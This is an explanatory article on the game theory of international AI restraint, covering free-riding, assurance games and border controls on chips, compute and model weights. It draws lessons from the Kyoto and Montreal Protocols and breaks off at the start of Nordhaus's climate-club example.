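# International coordination on AI development: free-riding and the limits of trade restrictions

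## Why countries may not restrain AI together, and where a border can stop it

In international coordination on AI development, governments try to agree on how fast and how safely companies and state laboratories may develop the technology. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which developers train on very large amounts of computing power ("compute"). In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called for slower progress so that safety research could catch up, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount these calls in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and name one obstacle, which is that each developer may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

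Governments reason the same way about each other, and no higher authority can hold them to an agreement. A government that cannot get an agreement can still block exports or imports at its own border. How much that achieves depends on why the agreement failed and which part of AI the restrictions cover.

### External costs and free-riding

An external cost is harm that an activity does to people who have no say in it and get no payment for it. Suppose an AI project is expected to bring its home country gains worth 10, along with harms worth 4 at home and 12 abroad. The home government sees a net gain of 6 and lets the project go ahead, although the world as a whole loses 6.

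Only some harms from AI cross borders. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. A country that lets AI displace its own office workers bears most of the harm itself. But a model that helps someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon can cause damage in any country, as can a system that its operators can no longer control.

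A country that restrains its AI development bears the burden of doing so, while other countries also become safer. Those countries can then free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Economists know this problem best from climate policy. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, blamed free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and found that without penalties on outsiders, only groups that cut emissions very little hold together.

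A country that burns less coal loses some money, but a country that holds back on AI may also fall under the power of one that did not. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. An American government believes that if it built such a system, it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. It also believes that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese military supremacy as bad as extinction. It therefore goes ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. Its calculation leaves out the rest of humanity, which also bears the 10 per cent risk.

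### When each country gains by cheating: the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists reduce such situations to a small table. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain frontier AI or to develop it, without knowing what the other will do. Each number is a country's score for an outcome, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
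| A develops | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by developing. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 2 instead of 1 if B develops. The same is true for B, so both develop and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. This is pure free-riding, and better information would not prevent it, because a country that was certain its rival was restraining would still develop.

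Penalties can solve this problem. If a country that develops AI loses more than 1 point through tariffs, sanctions or lost access to something it needs, restraint becomes its better choice whatever the other side does. But someone has to impose the penalty, and sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them too, so countries are again tempted to leave the job to others.

Repeated dealings can also help restrain countries, since each can threaten to answer cheating with cheating. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) see a difficulty in applying this to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks, arrives only once, and after that there is no next round in which to retaliate. In their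 model, the threat still works if a breakthrough in any one round is unlikely and the ordinary returns along the way are higher when both countries go slowly than when both race.

### When only trust is missing: the assurance game

Now suppose that both countries fear the technology enough to prefer joint restraint even to a lead of their own.

| | B restrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 3 |
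| A develops | A 3, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Each country now does best by matching the other. If the other restrains, restraint pays 4 and development pays 3. If the other develops, development still pays more, 2 against 1. Neither country wants to cheat, but each fears being the only one to hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint development, and in either one a country gains nothing by changing course on its own.

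If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to A and development is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is the better choice when *q* exceeds one half. If joint restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, *q* would only need to exceed one eighth. Katzke and Futerman base much of their optimism on the fact that the more dangerous the race is, the less certain a country needs to be about its rival, and so the less perfect the inspections have to be.

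*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) separates verification from enforcement, which people often treat together. Verification gives a country information about what the other side is doing, while enforcement changes what the other side gains by cheating. Verification is the better remedy for an assurance game, because that information can be enough for countries to cooperate.

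Verification is difficult because inspections that reveal enough to reassure a rival may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected country. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman regard this trade-off as the main reason why arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman concede that agreements on AI in general would probably fail for this reason, because military and civilian uses look alike and run through the whole economy. They are more hopeful about superintelligence projects, which at present would need the very largest data centres, and other countries can see those from outside. This argument would weaken if developers learned to spread such training over many sites. Secrecy also makes restraint harder between firms. Fudenberg and Koh model two developers that can each speed up or pause at any moment. When progress inside a firm stays hidden for some time before release,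 a firm that abandons a mutual slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so the slowdown is harder to sustain. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### When one country prefers the race: different goals

The two games above assume that both countries prefer joint restraint to joint development, but some governments may not. In the next table, A has the same scores as in the assurance game, but B gives joint development 3 and joint restraint 2.

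| | B restrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 4, B 2 | A 1, B 4 |
| A develops | A 3, B 1 | A 2, B 3 |

B develops AI regardless of what A does, and A, knowing this, develops it too. The outcome is the same as in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would prefer mutual restraint, but B would reject an agreement to restrain AI even if everyone were certain to keep it. A government may have these preferences because it puts growth, military strength or self-reliance above safety, or because it has so far had little of the technology. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. To countries where few people use AI, a freeze could look like a way of making other countries' lead permanent.

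Verification doesn't help here, because B's intentions are already known, but compensation might. If the scores are treated as money, moving from joint development to joint restraint gains A 2 and costs B 1, so a payment of 1.5 from A to B leaves both better off. B could still take the money and develop alone for a score of 4, so A has to stop paying and resume its own work as soon as B breaks the deal. The alternative is pressure, but the penalty must exceed 2 points, whereas anything over 1 was enough in the prisoner's dilemma. Pressure also leaves B worse off than it would be without any agreement, so B will want to leave as soon as the pressure eases.

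### What decides which game is being played

The scores in all three tables are invented, and much of the argument over AI races is about which table is closest to the truth. Abraham and colleagues offer a simple test. The country that reaches AGI first gets a prize *F*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *S*. A country that goes slowly while its rival races still has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either country races, both bear a loss *c* from the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) is greater than *c*, and an assurance game if it is smaller. With *F* at 10, *S* at 2 and *x* at 0.3, a country gains by racing against a slower rival if *c* is below 1.6, but the loss outweighs the gain if *c* is above 1.6. In both games, the best response to a racing rival is to race, because the rival's racing already exposes both countries to the risk.

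Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, in their case by argument. They start with the payoffs they attribute to advocates of racing, in which a country scores 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint and 2 for joint racing. They lower joint racing to 1 because of its dangers, lower racing alone to 3 because rivals may catch up through theft or sabotage, and raise joint restraint to 5 because of the gains from cooperation. They warn against reading much into the exact figures, and only the order matters. But a government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will not accept the cut from 4 to 3 for racing alone, and without that cut the conclusion is much less secure.

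Other models give similar results. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that loss of control would harm both the developer and its rival. They find that pausing becomes each state's own best choice once that harm is large enough compared with the advantage of winning. In another case they find, the leader pauses and the country behind takes the opportunity to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a US-China prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, and finds conditions for cooperation only after adding shared risks that build up over time. The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it looks, because each assumes a shared danger and none measures how large that danger is or how large governments think it is.

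Beliefs about danger can even remove a difference in goals. In the game that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes, two players who both cut corners earn 2 each per round, against 1 each if both are careful, so they gain nothing by agreeing to be careful in any single round. Over the whole race, careful play is worth 59 to each player, and careless play is worth 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Both would therefore be better off careful once the risk of disaster passes roughly 13 per cent.

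### The layers of AI at which a border measure can act

To penalize or pressure a country over AI, other countries need something to withhold. They could withhold physical goods, a file, or services delivered over a network, and the differences among these matter for customs enforcement.

| Layer | What crosses the border | Form | What a measure there mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Equipment and spare parts | Physical good | Where firms can make chips, and so later where they can build AI |
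| AI chips | Processors and servers | Physical good | Where developers build AI, and how much of it they can run |
| Data centres | Rented computing time | Service | Which foreign customers can build AI |
| Model weights | The trained model itself | File | Both building and use |
| Online services | Requests and answers | Service | Use |
| Products made with AI | Finished goods or work | Good or service | Use, at one remove |

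Chipmaking machines and chips are the easiest to stop at a border, because officials can inspect and count them. They can still reach a forbidden buyer through diversion, the illegal onward movement of controlled goods. A ban on the machines also works slowly, because it limits the chips a country can make in later years but does not remove the chips it already has.

Through remote access, a developer can rent computing power from chips in another country and train a model on hardware that it could not legally import. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that the companies that rent out compute could police remote access. These companies already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware, and could probably tell a large training run from other work and measure its size. They could not learn what data a customer was training on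 without seeing the customer's code and data. The scheme also needs many countries to adopt it, because AI work would otherwise move to places with laxer oversight, which economists call leakage.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as a file. The file can be copied abroad without going through customs, and the original stays in place. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download and run, which leaves border measures little to restrict. Weights that a company keeps private may also end up abroad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that AI companies could not stop a well-resourced state determined to steal them.

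When a model is offered as an online service, its weights stay on the provider's computers and only requests and answers travel. The provider can refuse customers from a given country, and that country can block the provider. But using a model can also help someone build another through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note accusations that developers have distilled competitors' models through ordinary paid access.

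Trade restrictions are hardest to enforce on products made with AI. A machine part designed by an AI system looks like any other, so an importing country would need credible records of how the maker produced it.

### Export controls and import bans

An export control forbids selling or sending something abroad, or requires a licence for it. An import ban forbids bringing in or using a foreign product or service. The two give power to different countries. Export controls suit a country that has something others lack. Controls on machines, chips, rented compute and model weights can affect where developers build frontier AI, as long as the buyer can neither make the input nor get it elsewhere. Export controls do not need the buyer's consent, which makes them attractive when an agreement has failed.

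Import bans suit a country with a large market, but they directly control only the use of AI on its own territory. The foreign developer keeps its chips, staff and other customers. Its lost sales are the kind of penalty needed to solve a prisoner's dilemma, but they have to outweigh the gain from developing alone. They may not do so for a developer that has a big home market or that its government finances for military reasons. The ban also doesn't keep out harm from use abroad, since a pathogen made with the help of a foreign model can spread to a country that never allowed the model.

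## The Kyoto Protocol: why climate agreements stay small or weak

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first treaty to set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, and Nordhaus blamed its failure on free-riding. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to other countries. Kyoto's history shows how easily a country could leave the cutting to the rest.

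### What Kyoto required, and of whom

Kyoto capped the greenhouse gas emissions of the industrialised countries, including Russia and the former communist states of Europe, from 2008 to 2012. On average the caps were about 5 per cent below emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The European Community agreed to cut emissions by 8 per cent, the United States by 7, and Canada and Japan by 6. Russia only had to stay at its base-year level, and Australia could emit 8 per cent more. China, India and the other developing countries joined without any cap.

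The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. It objected that the treaty set no emissions caps for developing countries and would put American firms at a disadvantage, which was a complaint about free-riding. According to the economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Canada and Japan then feared that their industries would lose business to countries without caps, so they insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests and soils absorb. Other governments agreed in order to keep them in, so the treaty cut emissions by less.

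Russia's cap cost it nothing. Its emissions in 2005 were almost 29 per cent below the base year because its economy had changed so much since the end of communism, and it could sell its unused allowance to countries that were over their limits. Barrett points out that if those countries complied by buying Russia's surplus, world emissions might be no lower than without a treaty.

Canada had a real target of cutting emissions to 6 per cent below the base-year level, but by 2005 its emissions were 25 per cent above that level. The government gave up on the target, and Canada withdrew from the protocol in 2011.

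The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced jointly negotiated caps with pledges that each country writes for itself and that are not legally binding. Nearly every country joined, whereas only 37 had taken on caps under Kyoto. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) calls Kyoto narrow but deep and Paris broad but shallow. Kyoto was deep only by comparison, since Barrett expected it to have no noticeable effect on the climate.

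Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, partly blames Kyoto's negotiators, who worked on targets and timetables and neglected what would make countries join and comply. But he argues that even the cleverest diplomats can't always get the best treaty, because countries are free to refuse it.

### Why only three countries hold together

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much a treaty can achieve if it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it even though no world government can compel them to. He used a test that other economists had applied to price-fixing cartels, in which a coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

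The simplest version of the model appears in Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's food and agriculture agency, the FAO. There are *N* identical countries, and each chooses an amount *q* of abatement, meaning pollution that it avoids. If *Q* is the total abatement of all countries, each country's payoff is

*bQ* − *cq*²/2

Here *b* is what each country gains from one unit of abatement anywhere, and *c* sets how fast a country's own costs rise as it abates more.

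An outsider considers only itself. Another unit of abatement brings it *b* and costs it *cq*, so it abates until the two are equal, at *q* = *b*/*c*. The members of a coalition of *k* countries choose what is best for the group. Another unit brings *b* to each of the *k* members, so each member abates until another unit costs it *kb*, at *q* = *kb*/*c*.

Now one member considers leaving. It would cut its own abatement from *kb*/*c* to *b*/*c*. The members that remain would no longer count its benefit, so each of the other *k* − 1 would cut its abatement by *b*/*c*. Total abatement would fall by 2(*k* − 1)*b*/*c*, and the leaver would therefore lose 2(*k* − 1)*b*²/*c* in benefits. Its saving in costs would be (*k*² − 1)*b*²/2*c*. It stays only if the saving is no larger than the loss:

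(*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/2 ≤ 2(*k* − 1), which simplifies to (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0.

The condition holds only for values of *k* from 1 to 3. With three members, each is exactly as well off inside as outside, and Barrett assumes that it then joins. Membership is limited because the loss from leaving grows in proportion to the number of members, while the saving from leaving grows with the square of that number. Both *b* and *c* drop out of the calculation. Cheaper abatement makes membership less costly but free-riding more rewarding to the same degree.

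Ten countries with *b* = *c* = 1 give these results.

| Members | Total abatement | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

With no agreement, each country earns 9.5, and if all ten cooperate, each earns 50. But a country that left the full coalition would earn 81.5, because the other nine would still abate 9 units each. A coalition of four also breaks up, because each member earns 14 and could earn 15.5 by leaving. In a coalition of three, members earn 11.5 and the seven outsiders earn 15.5. Every country would rather be an outsider, and the model does not determine which three join.

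The three members raise the combined payoff of all ten countries from 95 to 143, out of a possible 500, which is about 12 per cent of the available gain. With a hundred countries, three would still join, but they would achieve only about a tenth of 1 per cent of the possible gain. With two countries, both sign and get the whole gain, which matters for whether the model fits a pause between the United States and China.

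### Which assumptions produce the number three

Many real treaties have far more than three members. Barrett argues that a treaty with many signatories probably asks for little more than they would do anyway. When he changed his model's formulas for costs and benefits, the stable number of members ranged from none to all *N*, but large coalitions formed only where full cooperation would bring very little gain. The exact number three therefore depends on the formulas, while the conclusion that large coalitions achieve little is more general. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this work and reports limits of two to four members in the basic models with identical countries.

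Barrett also assumes that members do whatever is best for the coalition as a whole, so every new member raises what the others have to do. In Harstad's version, each member instead counts the other members' benefit at only a fraction *w* of its own, and the largest stable group has 1 + 2/*w* members. A weight of one gives Barrett's three members, and a weight of one half gives five. In the ten-country example, a weight of two ninths is low enough for all ten to join. Each then abates 3 units instead of 10 and earns 25.5. That is about half of what full cooperation would bring, but well above the 11.5 that members and the 15.5 that non-members earn when three countries cooperate fully.

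This is Harstad's explanation of the move from Kyoto to Paris, and it makes modest pledges look sensible. It holds only if the weight *w* is above zero. A government that pledges only what it already planned to do has a weight of zero, and an agreement made of such pledges changes nothing. Harstad adds that some countries would join an ambitious treaty anyway, such as EU members that can't easily stay out when the others are in. If there are enough of these countries, or if few are left to attract, the loss from lower ambition outweighs the gain from extra members.

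The basic model also lets countries choose only once. If the ten countries instead choose every year, they can all abate 10 units until someone cheats, then return to 1 permanently. A country that drops to 1 while the others stay at 10 gets 90.5 that year and 9.5 in every later year, instead of 50 every year. A country gains nothing by cheating if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, and Barrett showed that this threshold is the same for any number of countries.

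The threat of punishment is weak because, once a country had cheated, all ten would be earning 9.5 instead of the 50 they could earn by cooperating, and they would want to start cooperating again. A country that foresees this has little reason to fear being punished. When Barrett allowed only punishments that the others would want to carry out, large groups could again sustain full cooperation only where it gained them little. Harstad adds that if the others notice cheating only some of the time, members may have to settle for smaller cuts, while better monitoring allows deeper ones.

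Other researchers assume that one country's departure might lead others to leave too, whereas in Barrett's model the remaining members stay together. If a group of eight lost a member, the remaining seven would not be stable, and neither would six, so the coalition would shrink to five. In the ten-country example, a member of the eight earns 34. It could earn 51.5 by leaving if the other seven stayed, but only 29.5 if the group fell to five, so it stays. The group sizes that last under this reasoning are 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. The result requires governments to predict the chain of departures correctly and to believe that no country that leaves will return.

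Contract length can also help sustain a larger coalition. Battaglini and Harstad built a model in which countries invest in clean energy as well as cutting emissions. A country that has already invested can cut more cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter cap at the next negotiation. Countries that expect a negotiation soon therefore invest less. If one country stays out, the rest may sign only a short agreement, hoping it will come back, and the resulting drop in investment hurts the absent country too. That extra loss discourages countries from staying out. By Harstad's formulas, if countries value the next period at 0.9 of the present one, 21 can cooperate when the costs of clean investment and of using less energy rise equally fast. If the cost of clean investment rises twice as fast, only four can. Other economists changed the model's timing so that short agreements no longer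 discourage investment, and found small coalitions again.

Real countries are also unequal, which usually makes cooperation harder. Grabisch and colleagues cite work in which large coalitions form only when they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little from the damage, and those countries contribute little to the cuts. Payments between countries can bring reluctant ones in. Canada's exit from Kyoto and the American exit from Paris led Grabisch and colleagues to study a charge for leaving, which made larger coalitions stable in their example. But someone would have to collect the charge, and a country that is leaving has little reason to pay. Tariffs, by contrast, can be imposed on outsiders without their consent.

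Climate treaties cannot settle which of these models is right. Harstad counts Kyoto and Paris as only two observations.

### Leakage: what happened to emissions outside the treaty

In Barrett's simple model, outsiders abate *b*/*c* whatever the members do. In practice, a treaty can lead outsiders to pollute more. If members make it expensive to burn coal, steel and cement production may move to countries without caps, where the added emissions offset part of the members' cut. The usual measure of this leakage is the rise in emissions outside the treaty as a share of the cut inside it. Most of the simulations of Kyoto gave rates between 5 and 40 per cent, and one gave 130 per cent, which would mean that the treaty raised world emissions.

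Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, looked for leakage in trade records from 40 countries and 12 industries between 1995 and 2007. They estimated the carbon dioxide emitted in making traded goods, including their inputs, and compared trade between pairs of countries before and after one of the two ratified a binding cap. Their statistical model included a separate effect for each country in each year, which controlled for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners at once, such as a boom at home.

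They found that a cap raised the amount of carbon in a country's imports from a country without one by about 8 per cent, and made those imports about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. They found solid evidence of leakage in at least five of the twelve industries, including basic metals and paper, but no sign of it in textiles or wood products. The 8 per cent measures the growth in imported carbon, so it isn't comparable to the leakage rates from the simulations.

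Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimated each country's carbon footprint to see whether imports cancelled the emissions savings at home. The footprint counts the emissions from producing everything a country's residents consume or invest in, wherever it was made. Simply comparing countries with and without caps could mislead, because those that accepted caps may already have been on the way to lower emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries took on caps, assuming that a government's view of the court does not otherwise affect emissions.

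"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimates that a Kyoto cap lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but left its carbon footprint unchanged. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. The paper concludes that the treaty had at best no effect on world emissions.

That conclusion is less secure than the finding that some leakage occurred. The data in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* end in 2007, a year before the caps took effect, so the estimates measure how countries behaved after ratifying but before the limits applied. Both studies also treat every cap alike, although Russia's required no cuts and Canada's required large ones. Most countries ratified in 2002, which was also China's first year in the World Trade Organization. If members of the court had other reasons to buy more from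 China after that date, the footprint study would wrongly attribute the increase to Kyoto. The bilateral study is less open to this objection because it includes separate effects for every country and year.

Governments could offset leakage by taxing imports for the carbon emitted in making them. Barrett thinks the tax would be hard to calculate, because two identical products from the same country can have very different carbon footprints. It would also not solve the free-riding problem.

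### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

In Barrett's model, each unit of abatement does the same amount of good. But some dangers do little damage until the world crosses a threshold, after which the damage is severe. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran an experiment, published in 2012 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, to test how people cooperate in such a case.

Students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the other ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

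If each student buys 15 chips, the group reaches the threshold of 150 and each pays €6. A student who expects the others to buy their 135 could save €6 by buying nothing, but would lose €15 because the group would miss the threshold. Buying is the best choice as long as the others buy too, so the students are in an assurance game. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Groups also did well when they knew the threshold but not the exact size of the loss.

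In another version, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Once the group has bought 100, each further chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each student, and every chip also pays each student €0.05. A student who buys a €1 chip therefore gets back only €0.20, while the ten students together get €2. The group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but no student gains by buying the €1 chips, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Contributions collapsed, and catastrophe became almost certain.

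In 2014, in *Nature Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg reported a second experiment, again with groups of ten, that varied the range of possible thresholds. When the range was narrow, groups often avoided the catastrophe. Above a certain width, they almost always failed. The payoffs from the first experiment explain this dividing line. If the range is *R* chips wide, one more chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the price of €1 only if *R* is below about 16. Better knowledge of the danger thus makes no difference to cooperation until the range is narrow enough, at which point cooperation improves sharply.

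The experiments help explain why governments can agree on a climate goal and still not cut their emissions enough to meet it. The players were students who played for small sums, had equal resources, faced equal losses, and knew the exact range in which the threshold lay. Governments do not know that range for the climate, and some expect to lose much more than others.

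## Trade penalties against outsiders: the Montreal Protocol and the climate club

The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty signed in 1987, ten years before Kyoto, penalised countries for staying out. It controls the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols, foam and cleaning fluids, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so countries had the same temptation to free-ride as with carbon dioxide, but every country eventually joined.

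The first version of the treaty required industrialised countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their production and consumption of three halons. Members later agreed to phase out these chemicals completely. Industrialised countries had until the end of 1995 to phase out CFCs, and developing countries had until 2010.

### What Article 4 banned

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members on 1 January 1990 and to stop exporting to them on 1 January 1993. The original 1987 text applied the export ban only to developing-country members, and later amendments extended it to all members. An outsider that made no CFCs would therefore lose its supply, while members could reduce their use in stages.

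Article 4 exempts countries that have not joined the treaty but keep to its limits and report their data. It treats a country that has joined but refused the controls on one chemical as an outsider for that chemical.

The ban extended to goods containing the chemicals. In June 1991 the members adopted UNEP's *Annex D* (1991), which lists car and truck air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pre-polymers (ingredients for foam). The list took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-members.

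Customs officers sort goods by code, and the codes did not show which refrigerators used CFCs. An American guide, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, matched the list with customs codes but described the codes as only a starting point, because someone still had to check what was in the product. Car air conditioners had no code of their own, so the guide gave the codes for vehicles that might have them.

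The Montreal Protocol's trade clause with the widest reach, which was never used, covered the huge range of goods made with CFCs that contained none when finished, from circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents to flash-frozen food. Article 4 gave members until 1 January 1994 to decide whether they could restrict such goods from non-members. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the members' expert panel found in 1993 that laboratories could detect traces in some of the goods, at great expense, but none in others, such as electronics. The panel judged that testing would cost far more than it was worth to the ozone layer. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the members accepted that a ban was "not feasible" for the time being and asked the panel to review the question at intervals.

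### Why almost every country joined

*An International Climate Success Story*, by the American policy group the Climate Leadership Council, reports that only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major producers, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan. By 1997 it had 163 members. The 24 countries still outside had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer.

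South Korea is the clearest case of the trade threat helping to bring a country into the protocol. Its growing domestic production of the chemicals met 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Switching was also expected to cost much more than the aid on offer. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and its main markets were the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992. Electronics were the standard example of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and a year later the members decided that they could not ban such goods. The threat to those exports therefore seems to have worked before anyone had established that customs officers could enforce it.

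The trade ban put less pressure on India and China, which had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population and home markets large enough to support their own production. By early 1990 the import ban was in force and developing countries already had their ten-year delay, but very few apart from Mexico had joined. India and China said they would join only with adequate financial help. At a London meeting that year, members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. It received $160 million for 1991 to 1993, another $80 million to cover India and China, and $510 million for the next three years. Membership then rose quickly. The fund also led some countries to rapidly acquire factories for the chemicals so they could claim more compensation.

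Concentrated production helped. Compliance in much of eastern Europe and central Asia, for instance, depended heavily on the Russian government. *Russia's Non-Compliance Tests the Ozone Regime* (1996) describes Russia as the region's only producer and the main supplier to at least 20 countries moving away from communism. Producing countries also had a reason to get their customers to join the protocol. From 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption, so every sale to a non-member used up part of their allowance.

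Substitutes turned out to be better and cheaper than industry had forecast. In 1987 American manufacturers insisted that no economically viable alternatives existed. DuPont, the main American producer, predicted in 1989 that methods using no fluorocarbons would replace 32 per cent of CFCs by 2000, and raised the figure to 49 per cent in 1993. Texas Instruments redesigned its electronics production and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs. A company that saves money by switching has no reason to keep using CFCs. The treaty also contributed, because once it was clear that the main markets would close to CFCs, chemical companies could expect buyers for whatever replaced them.

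Many countries also stood to gain a great deal at home. Researchers cited by the OECD estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without controls, double under the original treaty, and peak at about 10 per cent above normal around 2060 under the stricter limits of 1992. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. These countries were willing to bear some cost before others had promised anything.

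The OECD thought it impossible to separate the effects of these causes, but the order of events suggests where each mattered most. Rich producers began the treaty largely for their own benefit, the fund brought in India and China, and the trade ban then left smaller countries with few places to buy the chemicals or sell goods that used them.

### How a ban gains force as countries join

Barrett's model with ten identical countries shows why the order mattered. Without penalties, only three countries cooperate. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each country loses 5 points for every partner it can no longer trade with.

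| Countries already in | Next country's payoff if it stays out | Its payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | −35.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 36.5 | 50 |

The first country to join would lose its trade with all nine others and gain nothing. With five members, the next country would save a little trade by joining, but that trade would be worth less than its deeper cuts would cost. Once six have joined, each remaining country does better by joining too. After all ten have joined, a member that left would earn 36.5 instead of 50. Without the ban, it would earn 81.5 by leaving.

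The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which either everyone joins or nobody does. The penalty must be large enough, however, because members would still leave the full group if each lost trading partner reduced their payoff by less than 3.5 points. These numbers are invented, but they fit the OECD's account, in which the incentive to join grew as the market outside the treaty shrank. Montreal began with much of the critical mass it needed because the major producers were in from the start.

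### What the treaty left uncontrolled

Developing countries could join the Montreal Protocol without cutting consumption at once. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption fell by 88 per cent in the European Union but almost doubled in China and almost tripled in India.

The two timetables also helped smugglers. The OECD put illegal trade at about 20,000 tonnes a year in 1997, roughly half of what the European Union had consumed in 1994. Owners of old air conditioners and refrigerators in rich countries still wanted CFCs, and black-market CFCs cost less than the substitutes. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally, rich countries could make some to supply them, and recycled CFCs were exempt from the limits. Smugglers could therefore label new CFCs as recycled, or divert shipments that were supposedly only passing through a country. In 1997 the members agreed to license all imports and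 exports of the chemicals. The OECD thought more aid would have shortened developing countries' delay and left less legal trade for smugglers to disguise their shipments as.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A ban like Montreal's would be hard to apply to carbon dioxide, because almost every product takes some fossil fuel to make. Nordhaus therefore proposed a penalty that does not depend on how a product was made. Each member of his climate club keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits. Members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus argued that non-members harm other countries through all their emissions, including those from goods they never export. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a duty on the carbon in its exports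 would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

In his worked example, the other high-income countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year at 2011 prices.

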